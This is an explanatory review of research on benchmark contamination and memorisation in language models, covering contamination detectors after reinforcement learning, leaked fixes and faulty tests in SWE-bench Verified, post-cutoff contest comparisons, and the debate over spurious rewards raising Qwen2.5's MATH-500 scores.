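In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (October 2025), Wang, Li and colleagues tested contamination detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated. They used six tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, OlympiadBench, Minerva and the science test GPQA. They added half of each test's questions, with solutions written by a stronger reasoning model, to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The other half remained unseen. Qwen averaged 47.2% on the six tests after SFT with the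 leaked questions, compared with 38.4% after SFT without them.

The team then trained the contaminated models with GRPO on questions from outside the tests. An outside tester would not have the leaked solutions, so the team ran the detectors on eight answers that the model wrote to each question. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the six tests. The first two columns of figures are for Qwen, and the last is for a second experiment, in which the team contaminated four finished reasoning models.

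| Detector | Sign of a seen question | After leaked SFT | After GRPO | Finished models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Lower NLL than under a model trained on similar data | 89.1 | 80.1 | 60.4 |
| Loss | Low average NLL | 75.5 | 61.3 | 58.3 |
| Min-K% | Low NLL on the least likely tokens | 75.0 | 61.3 | 58.1 |
| Max-K% | Low NLL on the most likely tokens | 69.8 | 52.4 | 54.9 |
| Ref | Lower NLL than under another model | 65.5 | 60.1 | 51.2 |
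| CDD | Sampled answers that closely resemble one another | 55.8 | 55.3 | 52.0 |
| Zlib | Low NLL for the text's compressed length | 53.4 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| Verbatim | Ability to reproduce the question's wording | 52.8 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Neighbor | Lower NLL than for slightly altered copies | 50.7 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| Min-K%++ | As Min-K%, rescaled against alternative tokens | 49.6 | 43.6 | 56.3 |

(For Ref after GRPO, the paper prints an average of 58.1, but its six results average 60.1.)

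Half of the detectors did little better than guessing even before GRPO. Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% worked at first, but longer training on 10,000 questions brought their AUROCs close to 50%, which is chance, after 156 steps. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for far longer, at 10,400 steps. Wang and colleagues expect that extensive GRPO would make every detector fail, but LiRA was still well above chance in the table. Results for single tests are also noisy. Half of an AIME test is 15 questions, so the standard error of an AUROC near 50% is about 11 points.

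Forgetting the leaked questions may explain some of the fall in detection for Qwen, but two results count against it as the main cause. Detection fell just as far when GRPO included the leaked questions, which should have refreshed the model's memory, and four more rounds of SFT on clean data did not hide the contamination. The team also argues against forgetting on the grounds that the contaminated Qwen model kept an advantage of 7.1 points after GRPO, but that figure compares it with a clean model that had no GRPO. When both models had GRPO, they averaged 45.6% and 40.5%, so the advantage fell from 8.8 points before GRPO to 5.0 after it. For Llama, it fell only from 7.4 to 6.3.

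Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping in GRPO. GRPO compares a token's probability under the updated model with its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once the ratio passes a set limit, clipping stops that token from pushing the update further. GRPO lowered the AUROC of the Loss detector from 75.5% to 61.3% with clipping, but only to 73.3% without it. The team found the same pattern with RAFT, which trains a model on its own correct answers. Plain RAFT left the detector at 77.5%, while RAFT++, a version with clipping, lowered it to 57.6%. Removing the clipping from RAFT++ raised it to 74.4%.

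Their mathematical explanation concerns the gap that the detectors rely on:

gap = average NLL of correct answers to unseen questions − average NLL of correct answers to seen questions

For a small training step of size η, the average NLL of the correct answers to a question changes by about

−η × μ + η × β

Here μ is the average push towards correct answers, and β is the covariance between an answer's NLL and the total push it receives. A model's correct answers to unseen questions vary more than those to seen questions, and some are very unlikely. Without clipping, training strongly raises the probability of these unlikely answers, so they make up more of what the model writes and keep the average NLL for unseen questions high. Clipping weakens that push, so the model settles on its usual correct answers and the NLL for unseen questions falls towards the level for seen questions.

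The proof assumes a simplified model and reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves, and part of the argument about the size of β is informal. The experiments with and without clipping are better evidence than the proof.

In the second experiment, the team took four finished reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and added a last training step, applying SFT only to leaked questions with full chains of thought. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, yet even LiRA averaged only about 60%. The models' answers had become more likely by about the same amount on the seen and unseen halves of each test. Wang and colleagues infer that the models learned a way of reasoning that carried over to similar questions. If so, some of the gain may reflect useful learning, but the developer would still have trained on the test.

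A negative result from these detectors is therefore very weak evidence that a reasoning model wasn't trained on the test. The team proposes that developers release checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from earlier in training. Testers could then run the detectors on the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This would help in the first experiment's scenario but not in the second's, where the detectors failed straight after the contamination.

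### Asking the model to restore part of the test

If a model returns only text, a tester can hide part of a test item and ask the model to supply it. In the masked-option test, the tester gives the model a multiple-choice question, the correct answer and all but one of the wrong options, and asks it to write the missing option. Subject knowledge isn't enough to produce the exact wording of a wrong option, so reproducing a long and arbitrary one is good evidence that the question was in the training data. A failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can memorise the right answer without memorising the wrong ones.

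Short options are often easy to guess. If the others are 2, 4 and 8, then 16 is a natural choice for the fourth. When Reddy and Karmakar ran the test on their 513 MMLU questions, six models restored the exact option 14% of the time on average. The models also filled in a missing word from the question 47% of the time. A fluent reader who has never seen a question can often supply a missing word, so the success rate on newly written questions in the same format would be a better comparison than the near-zero chance rate the two researchers use.

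Their headline figure, that 72.5% of the questions show signs of memorisation, counts options with only half the words right. By that measure, DeepSeek-R1 restored 77% of the options, but it restored none exactly. They interpret this as a special form of memory. But R1 answered only 29% of a separate set of MMLU questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a fault in reading its output seems more likely.

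A model is less likely to pass by guessing if it has to complete a question from its opening words. This test matters in the dispute over Qwen2.5 and MATH-500, which the next section covers.

### Leaked fixes and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) applied this approach to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test with 500 tasks. Each task gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. Hidden tests then check whether the model's change works.

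In the February 2026 audit, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the original fix and could vary its prompts, so a second model checked that the prompts had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the changed line of code and its position in the file when given only a task's identification number.

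The examples OpenAI published from the audit show that leaks exist, but not how many of the 500 tasks they affect. The models may have learned the fixes from the projects' public code rather than from the benchmark. This makes little difference to the score, because they have seen the solution either way.

In the same audit, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 26 the tests checked for features missing from the description. The other 7 had various faults. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because models often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of it.

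Faulty tests lower the scores of models that solve the task as described, while leaked fixes raise the scores of models that remember them. The two also interact:

| | Sound tests | Faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model has not seen the fix | The score reflects skill | A correct solution can fail |
| Model has seen the fix | Memory can pass for skill | Memory can supply the missing details |

One set of hidden tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a programmer who fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails. Another task, from the web framework Django, requires an unmentioned parameter, edit_only. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

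A higher score on such tasks may only mean that a model has seen more of the fixes. A model that solved every other task and failed all 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so there was little room left for gains that didn't come from memorised fixes. Correcting the benchmark would take both new tasks and better tests, because leaked tasks reward memory and faulty tests penalise correct solutions. A tester can separate the two faults by scoring the sound tasks on their own and then adding the missing details to the descriptions of the faulty ones. If a model that failed a faulty task now solves it, the description was at fault.

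OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed". When models were questioned in the same way about SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, the leaks were fewer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Problems newer than the model

A model cannot have memorised a problem that did not exist during its training, so a tester can compare its scores on problems published before and after the training cutoff, the date of the newest training data. A drop in scores at the cutoff suggests that exposure helped on the older problems, provided that the newer ones are no harder. Unlike a text search, this comparison can also reveal a subtler form of leakage, in which developers use a test's scores to choose between versions of a model without ever training on the test.

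*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) is an ongoing evaluation that tests models on mathematics contests within hours or days of the problems' release. To check whether older contests had leaked into training data, it compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Suppose contestants at a certain rank scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A model that scores 50% on the 2025 test should then score about 60% on the 2024 test. If it scores 75% instead, difficulty does not explain the extra 15 points.

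Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected from human results, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest, which supports the explanation that AIME 2024 had leaked. For any one model, a 10-point excess could be luck, because the comparison rests on two 30-problem tests. Finding the same excess in many models does little to rule out luck, because they all answered the same questions. Luck is a much less likely explanation for a 40-point excess. The expected scores also depend on the assumption that whatever made one year's test harder for people made it equally harder for models.

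A contest's date shows when its exact problems became public, but similar problems may already have been online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and found similar ones for 8 of them, some on question-and-answer sites. They found a match for only one HMMT problem. Most of the matches were for easier problems, and the team believes they did not affect the overall results.

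MathArena has since expanded to proofs and research questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested by May 2026, scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. It also scored 98% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2026, which requires full proofs. On 103 questions from research papers that appeared between January and April 2026, it scored 74%.

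These scores are strong evidence against the idea that the best models' results on older contests come mainly from leaked answers. A model that solves 97% of new problems can gain at most 3 points from having seen old ones of the same difficulty. But OpenAI published GPT-5.5's system card in April 2026, two months after the AIME and HMMT contests, so the model could have seen the problems in training. Ruling this out would require knowing its training cutoff, including the cutoff for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Models released before February provide a cleaner test.

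Contests on which the best models score 97% can no longer separate those models, so the organisers also keep a harder set called Apex. It consists of 12 problems from 2025 contests that the leading models of August 2025 all failed to solve. GPT-5.5 later solved 80%. The problems had been public for months by then, so a high score on Apex is now evidence of progress on hard problems but no longer a check for contamination. Some of the apparent progress may also come from how the problems were selected, since the earlier models may have failed some of them only by bad luck.

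The research questions may also resemble material in the training data. A language model drafts them from the abstracts of new papers and checks that earlier work doesn't already contain the answer, and a team member then reviews them. However, a paper's main result may still have circulated in a talk or an earlier draft. The topics and difficulty also change from month to month, and testers have no contestants' results to adjust for this. They could instead use an older model whose training ended before any of the questions appeared. If its score falls by 5 points from one month's questions to the next, the new questions are probably about that much harder for similar models. Only a larger fall in the score of the model under test would then suggest that it had seen the earlier questions.

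## Deciding whether a gain after reinforcement learning is memory

A model's score can rise after reinforcement learning because the model has become better at solving problems, because training has made remembered answers easier to retrieve, or because training has led it to use a format or method it already knew. Researchers have debated this mostly for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba that many groups use as their starting model.

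### A random reward that raised the score

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with less and less informative ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
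| Majority vote | Matching the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a most common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss, regardless of whether they were right, produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding only correct answers. Changing the chance of a reward to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% gave similar gains, though at different speeds.

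The effect did not carry over to other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained nothing from the random and wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a similar contrast for SmolLM2 and OLMo-3. On nine checkpoints from those experiments, the correct reward raised the score in all 18 runs, while a random reward raised it in 26 runs and lowered it in 45.

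With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel out on average. Clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on each adjustment, upsets this balance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a limit of 20%. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further upward pushes but lets downward ones through. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, clipping does the opposite. A token that starts at 50% therefore tends to stay between 40% and 60%. A token that starts at 85% can't reach its upper limit, which would be 102%, but it still gets pushed back up if it falls below 68%. Over many steps, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

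When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the random reward no longer gave a reliable gain, although scores in single runs still rose or fell by chance. In a February 2026 revision, they made clipping their main explanation and warned that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in capability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how spread out the model's choices are. According to that paper, its training problems were probably not in Qwen2.5-Math's data, but the test problems could still have been.

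Clipping explains how noise can strengthen something the model already has, but not whether that is remembered answers or a useful way of solving problems.

### Completing a question from its opening words

Wu and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised the answers. They gave the models the first 60% of each question's text and had them continue it, always taking the most probable next token. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model reproduced the rest of the text exactly.

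| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In one case, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which doesn't indicate the rest of the question or its answer. The model completed the question with the original wording, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

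Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B is a better control, because the first Llama model correctly answered only 1.6% of the complete questions under the same settings. The instruction-tuned model's accuracy fell by about two thirds, from 43.6% on complete questions to 15.0% on truncated ones, while Qwen's fell by about a quarter, from 72.2% to 53.6%.

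The exact completions are strong evidence that much of MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data, and the zeros on newer benchmarks show that Qwen wasn't just good at guessing how questions end. But the completion test can miss contamination in a finished model. Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had only pretraining, completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 questions, while the finished Qwen3-8B completed 5.8%. Testers should therefore use the earliest available version of a model.

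### How low the starting score was

The size of a gain also depends on the starting model's score, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt. Wu and colleagues found that it scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen's official chat template (the fixed text that marks who is speaking) and 72.2% with the question alone. Removing the template raised the score by 21.6 points without any training, about as much as training with the random reward did.

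Adding the published gains to the 49.4% baseline gives 70.8% after training with the random reward and 78.5% with the correct one. Only the correct reward raised the model above the score it already got with the bare question, and by about 6 points rather than the published 29. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different evaluation settings.

Wu and colleagues see the return to 72.2% as a sign of memory, but it would also happen if training had only taught the model to cope with the template. Memory may account for part of the 72.2% score, but if so, the starting model already benefited from it.

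*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao's team, reports that even a prompt unrelated to the task improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat what worked examples or a request to reason step by step can achieve without further training. Before crediting reinforcement learning with a gain, testers should therefore try several prompts on the starting model and report the best score.

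### Training on newly generated arithmetic

To see whether random rewards work without contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, which they call RandomCalculation. The program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into expressions of up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step and once with ten-step expressions.

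One five-step expression is

45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.000365...

The usual verifier would almost never reward an answer to so many decimal places, so the team gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The team also adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero. An answer of 8586 would earn about 0.9998, while 8587 would earn just over 0.5.

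With the correct reward, Qwen improved steadily and passed the starting model's best result from 16 attempts per problem. A random reward made training unstable and gave at most a small gain on the five-step problems, which faded on the ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also needed the correct reward, but never passed its starting model's best result from 16 attempts.

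The results show that correct feedback can teach Qwen something it could not have memorised. They are weaker evidence about why random feedback worked on MATH-500, because the team changed the training problems and the form of the reward as well as the test. Random rewards would also fail here if they only strengthened Qwen's existing habits and those habits did not help with long arithmetic.

Wu and colleagues also report that after training with a random reward, the model's answers to MATH-500 stayed close to its answers before training. The overlap in wording was 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 on RandomCalculation. They take this as a sign of retrieval, but solutions to familiar kinds of problem may resemble each other more than long calculations do, whether or not the model remembers the answers.

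### Searching inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the remembered answers inside the network. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version of it that Shao's team had trained with spurious rewards. Across six mathematics tests, scores changed most on MATH-500 and MinervaMath and improved only slightly on LiveMathBench. When Yan and Li's team repeated the truncated-question test on other models, Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5, but Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B did not.

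The "paradox" in the title concerns perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text (e to the power of the average negative log-likelihood per token). As Qwen was trained with wrong-answer rewards, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues conclude that the training built a shortcut in Qwen from the prompt to a stored answer, at the expense of its general language ability.

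To locate the shortcut, the researchers copied activations from the trained model into the starting model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Copying worked well up to layer 20 but much less well from layer 21 onward. From this and several other probes, they infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to the signal.

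They then reset parts of the trained model to their original weights. On the MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked, the starting model scored 78% and the trained model 98%. Resetting part of layers 18 to 20 lowered this to 86%, which removed 12 of the 20 points gained. Resetting layers 21 and 22 lowered accuracy by only 6 points. Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% throughout.

This is decent evidence that layers 18 to 20 matter for the gain, but three details weaken the claim that they act as a switch for memory.

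- Yan and colleagues class a question as leaked if the model failed it before training and solved it afterwards. But the starting model solved 78% of these questions in the reset experiment, so many of the earlier failures must have come from chance or from the test settings.
- They treat MinervaMath as contaminated, although Qwen completed only 0.4% of its truncated questions for Wu and colleagues. A gain on that test is poor evidence of memory.
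- On MinervaMath, a model that kept only the trained weights of layers 18 to 22 scored 46%, less than the starting model's 50%. Those layers may be necessary for the gain, but they don't produce it by themselves.

Yan and colleagues also built an audit tool. A detector reads layer 19, and if it flags a prompt as likely to trigger memory, the tool halves the activity of 50 selected neurons. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had solved only after training, the detector flagged 79, and the model then failed 19 of those. Scores on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench did not change because the detector flagged none of those questions. Since the model had solved all 128 MATH-500 questions, any disturbance could only lower its score. Halving the activity of 50 random neurons on the same 79 questions would show how many of the 19 failures came from general damage.

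The 19 successes may all have depended on memory, but the other 109 of the 128 remained. The tool may have missed some stored answers, or much of the gain may come from something other than memory.

### The habit of reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues had already proposed another source of the gains, the model's use of code. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, even though it couldn't run the code and made up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) With the correct reward, code became more common at first but had fallen to 47% of answers by step 150. With each of the other rewards, code ended up more common than before training, and with the random reward it peaked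 at 95.6% of answers.

If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5% (0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0), a gain of 10 points, or roughly half the gain that the random reward produced. The estimate may be too high, because the model might choose code mainly for problems that suit it.

A more direct test is to force the habit without any training. Shao and colleagues made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

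| Model | Usual prompt | Forced to begin with code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0 | 7.8 |

The sentence helped both specialised mathematics models and hurt the other three. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points, more than two thirds of the gain from the random reward. The account also fits the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote code in 92% of its answers but did better without it. When training changed this habit, nearly all of the model's gain came from problems on which it switched from code to words.

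Code cannot fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They present code as one example of a habit that training can bring out, and mention less repetition as another.

### What each account predicts

If training with random rewards raises scores by making a model recall memorised answers, scores should rise on leaked tests but not on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. If it instead makes the model use a habit it already has more often, scores should also rise on new problems where the habit helps, and a prompt that forces the model to use the habit should produce much of the same gain.

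Results on newer tests tend to support memory as the explanation. On AIME 2024, the random and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the correct reward. On AIME 2025, which postdates the model's training data, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But each of these tests has only 30 problems. On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues found that accuracy improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards, and they attributed the small gain to better formatting. LiveMathBench is also much harder for this model than MATH-500. Wu and colleagues found that the model solved only 7% of it, so a useful habit might not have raised the score much.

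The effect of forcing code suggests that the gain comes more from habit than from memory. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model relying on stored answers could not do. It stopped using code when they retold the problem as a different story, so the habit seems to depend on familiar wording.

Both accounts could be partly right. Wu and colleagues found Python code in Qwen's answers to truncated questions, which suggests that it may have seen the problems together with solutions in code. If so, asking for code could also make a stored solution easier to retrieve.

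A cleaner experiment would test the starting model and the model trained with random rewards on problems at the level of MATH-500 with changed numbers and new answers, such as the simple variants in MATH-Perturb. If the 21-point gain disappeared, it would have come from remembered answers, but if most of it remained, a habit or a better format would be the likelier cause.

### A score for memorisation

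The Qwen dispute relies on guesses about what was in the training data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, avoided this problem by training models on their own puzzles and measuring how much the models memorised.

One study used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Ann says, "At least one of us is a knave," and Bob says, "Ann is a knave." If Ann were a knave, her statement would be true, which is impossible. She is therefore a knight, and Bob is the knave. If Ann instead says, "We are both knaves," and Bob's statement stays the same, Ann must be a knave, because a knight could not say this. Her statement is then false, so Bob is a knight. The same kind of reasoning solves both puzzles, but a model that repeats the first answer gets the second puzzle wrong.

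The memorisation score, called LiMem, is

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and still solves 50 of those 80 in altered form. Its consistency ratio is 50/80, or 0.625. The score multiplies the model's accuracy, 0.8, by the share of solved puzzles it fails in altered form, 0.375. The result is 0.30, which means the model solved 30 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

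A score of 0.30 could also come from a model that solves just 30 puzzles and fails all of them once altered, so a tester should report accuracy alongside the score. A low score shows skill only if accuracy is high, since a model that solves nothing scores zero. A model that has memorised nothing can still score above zero by chance, and one with an independent 80% probability of solving any puzzle would score 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Measuring the score on unseen puzzles gives a baseline for this. Xie and colleagues found higher scores on the training puzzles than on unseen ones.

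The result also depends on the type of change. The researchers replaced all or part of a statement, changed names, reordered statements and swapped the roles so that knights lie. Changing a statement exposed more memorisation than most changes of wording. Swapping the roles pushed accuracy close to zero and gave Llama 3 8B a memorisation score of about 0.8. The researchers suggest that the model may expect knights to be truthful. If so, this score reflects trouble accepting an odd definition rather than memory of the training puzzles.

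### Memorising and learning at the same time

Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini with supervised fine-tuning, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a fixed number of people. Both models memorised heavily, with memorisation scores of around 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Yet they also improved on unseen puzzles, including ones with more or fewer people than they had trained on.

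As training went on, Llama's memorisation score rose, even though it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. Both can happen because the score is accuracy multiplied by that share. Suppose a model first solves 20% of the training puzzles and fails 80% of those after a change. Its score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and it solves 4% of the puzzles in both forms. Later it solves 90% and fails half of those after a change. Its score is now 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and it solves 45% of the puzzles in both forms, so it has both memorised and learned more.

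The learning did not require worked solutions. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the final answers, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. Llama improved even when every training answer was wrong. Each wrong answer misidentified at least one person but could be right about the rest, so it still carried some information. GPT-4o mini benefited from training when up to half of the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

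These experiments used SFT, so they don't show how much a model memorises during reinforcement learning. *Logic-RL* (2025) used the same score to compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written itself. Reinforcement learning led to higher accuracy on unseen puzzles, while the memorisation score barely rose and sometimes fell. However, the result comes from one kind of puzzle, and reinforcement learning can still lead a model to produce answers it memorised in pretraining, which is the concern with Qwen.

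A model can therefore both memorise and learn, and evidence of one (a high memorisation score or a gain on new items) doesn't rule out the other. The table shows how far each pattern of results narrows down the cause of a gain.

| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes test questions word for word | The questions were in its training data | Whether it also remembers the answers, and whether they caused the gain |
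| The score rises under a random reward | That part of the gain did not need correct feedback | Whether it came from remembered answers, a habit or a better format |
| A different prompt gives the starting model the same gain | Training mostly changed the format or brought out a habit | Whether the starting model's own score rests on memory |
| The trained model loses accuracy on value-changing edits | Reliance on remembered answers | Whether larger numbers, faulty edits or chance caused the loss |
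| It loses accuracy only on method-changing edits | Use of a familiar method where it no longer applies | Whether the edited problems are simply harder |
| The score rises on newly generated items, but only with correct rewards | Learning that works on new problems of that kind | Whether remembered answers also raised its scores on older tests |

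## Testing on harder and recombined versions of the trained task

A gain from reinforcement learning (RL) can hold on new problems of the trained kind but disappear when problems need more steps, follow a different rule or combine two skills. Finding where a gain stops requires test problems that differ from the training problems in a known way. Most benchmarks don't provide these because their developers split one collection of problems into training and test sets, so both sets contain the same kinds of problem.

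### Training on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much a model gains from training on the test. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training split and another copy, the "oracle", on its test split, and then gave both the test. They define the Oracle Performance Gap as

gap = (oracle's accuracy − ordinary model's accuracy) ÷ oracle's accuracy

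On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 87.04% after RL on the training split and 87.98% after RL on the test split. The relative gap is (87.98 − 87.04) ÷ 87.98, or 1.07%.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. HeadQA contains multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams, and DeepScaler contains competition mathematics.

| Benchmark | Starting model | RL, training split | RL, test split | Gap after RL | SFT, training split | SFT, test split | Gap after SFT |
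|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% | 42.0 | 64.2 | 34.6% |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% | 75.4 | 79.0 | 4.7% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% | 23.5 | 36.8 | 36.0% |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% | 35.5 | 52.2 | 32.0% |

Across both model sizes, the gap was at most 1.07% after RL and between 4.7% and 36% after SFT. It also stayed below 1.6% after RL with a different algorithm, with Llama 3 8B, and on general, medical and logical question answering.

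Chen and colleagues conclude that the test splits resemble the training splits too closely to measure generalisation. But the gap would also be small if RL memorises little, which is likely. SFT shows the model the answer to every test question, while the RL oracle had to find each answer within 25 attempts, five in each of five passes, and could learn nothing from a question it failed every time.

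A third possibility is that RL mostly taught the models a format or habit that helps on any similar problem. The MATH results fit this, since training the 7B model on only a tenth of the training split raised its score to 73.6%. But on GSM8K, a tenth of the data gave almost no gain.

The formula can also make a difference look smaller than it is. In the GSM8K example, the 3B model started at 83.02% and gained 4.02 points from training on the training split, compared with 4.96 from training on the test split. The ordinary model therefore got only 81% of the oracle's gain, although the reported gap is about 1%. In the other seven comparisons it got about 96% or more, so the main finding still holds.

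The contrast with SFT is weaker than it looks. SFT on the training split left the model below its starting score in all eight comparisons, and on MATH the 7B model fell from 68.8% to 42.0%. The large gaps therefore come from models that SFT had damaged, and better SFT might narrow them. The HeadQA figures are also doubtful. The paper prints the same two scores, 54.96% and 52.24%, for the starting models and the models fine-tuned on the test split, which suggests a copying error.

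### Splitting the test by difficulty, distance and rule

Chen and colleagues also tested models on problems easier or harder than those they were trained on. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each level. After training on Level 5, the hardest, the 7B model solved 64.0% of the Level 5 training problems, up from 52.0% before training. Models trained on the other levels averaged 54.9% on the same problems, 9.1 points lower. At Level 1, the corresponding gap was only 2.6 points.

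This is some evidence against the idea that RL memorises almost nothing, since training on particular hard problems helped much more with those problems than training on others did. But the 9.1 points could also reflect skill at hard problems in general. Comparing the model's gains on old and new Level 5 problems would help separate the two explanations. In a related experiment, the model trained on Level 5 scored 52.5% on new problems of that level, up from the starting model's 50.0%. That is a much smaller gain, but the difference is one problem out of 40, and the team chose which version of the model to test by its score on those new problems and the easier ones.

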